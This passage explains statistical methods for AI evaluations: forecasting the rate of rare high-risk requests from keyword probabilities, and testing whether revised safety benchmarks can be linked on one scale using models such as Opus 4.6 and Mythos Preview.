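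The researchers successfully forecast how often such high-risk requests would occur, even when the test set contained none. They tracked the probability of a telltale keyword instead of a complete harmful answer, because any exact long answer is very unlikely. The forecasts depended heavily on the assumed shape of the probability distribution. A method based on the log-normal distribution slightly underestimated the most extreme probabilities, and so greatly underestimated how often high-risk requests would occur.

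This approach could separate two models that both score 100%, which rescaling their scores cannot do. But it needs access to output probabilities, and it assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test. If attackers invent a new trick after release, the old pattern may not apply.

### When one scale is not enough

All linking assumes that the tests measure the same thing. Capability scores meet this assumption fairly well. Ho and colleagues' method gives each model a single number, which explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The prediction errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which a second component separated models with this profile from the rest.

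Safety scores appear to violate the assumption more seriously, given the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. For example, when Anthropic added requests about illegal drugs to its test of harmful requests, the score of Opus 4.6 fell from 99.64% to 99.27%. Using Opus 4.6 to link the two versions makes the new one 0.7 log-odds units harder. Mythos Preview scored 97.84% on the new version. If it would have matched Opus 4.6 on the old version, the new one is 1.8 units harder for Mythos Preview. The correction then depends on which model links the versions, and no single correction is right for both models.

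Evaluators can test whether two versions of an evaluation belong on one scale by linking them through several models. Each model provides an estimate of how much harder the new version is. If these estimates differ by more than their margins of error, the versions don't belong on one scale. The evaluator can then link each kind of behavior separately, such as refusing requests about drugs, refusing requests about weapons and answering harmless requests. Each of these scales would use fewer items, so its links would have wider margins of error.
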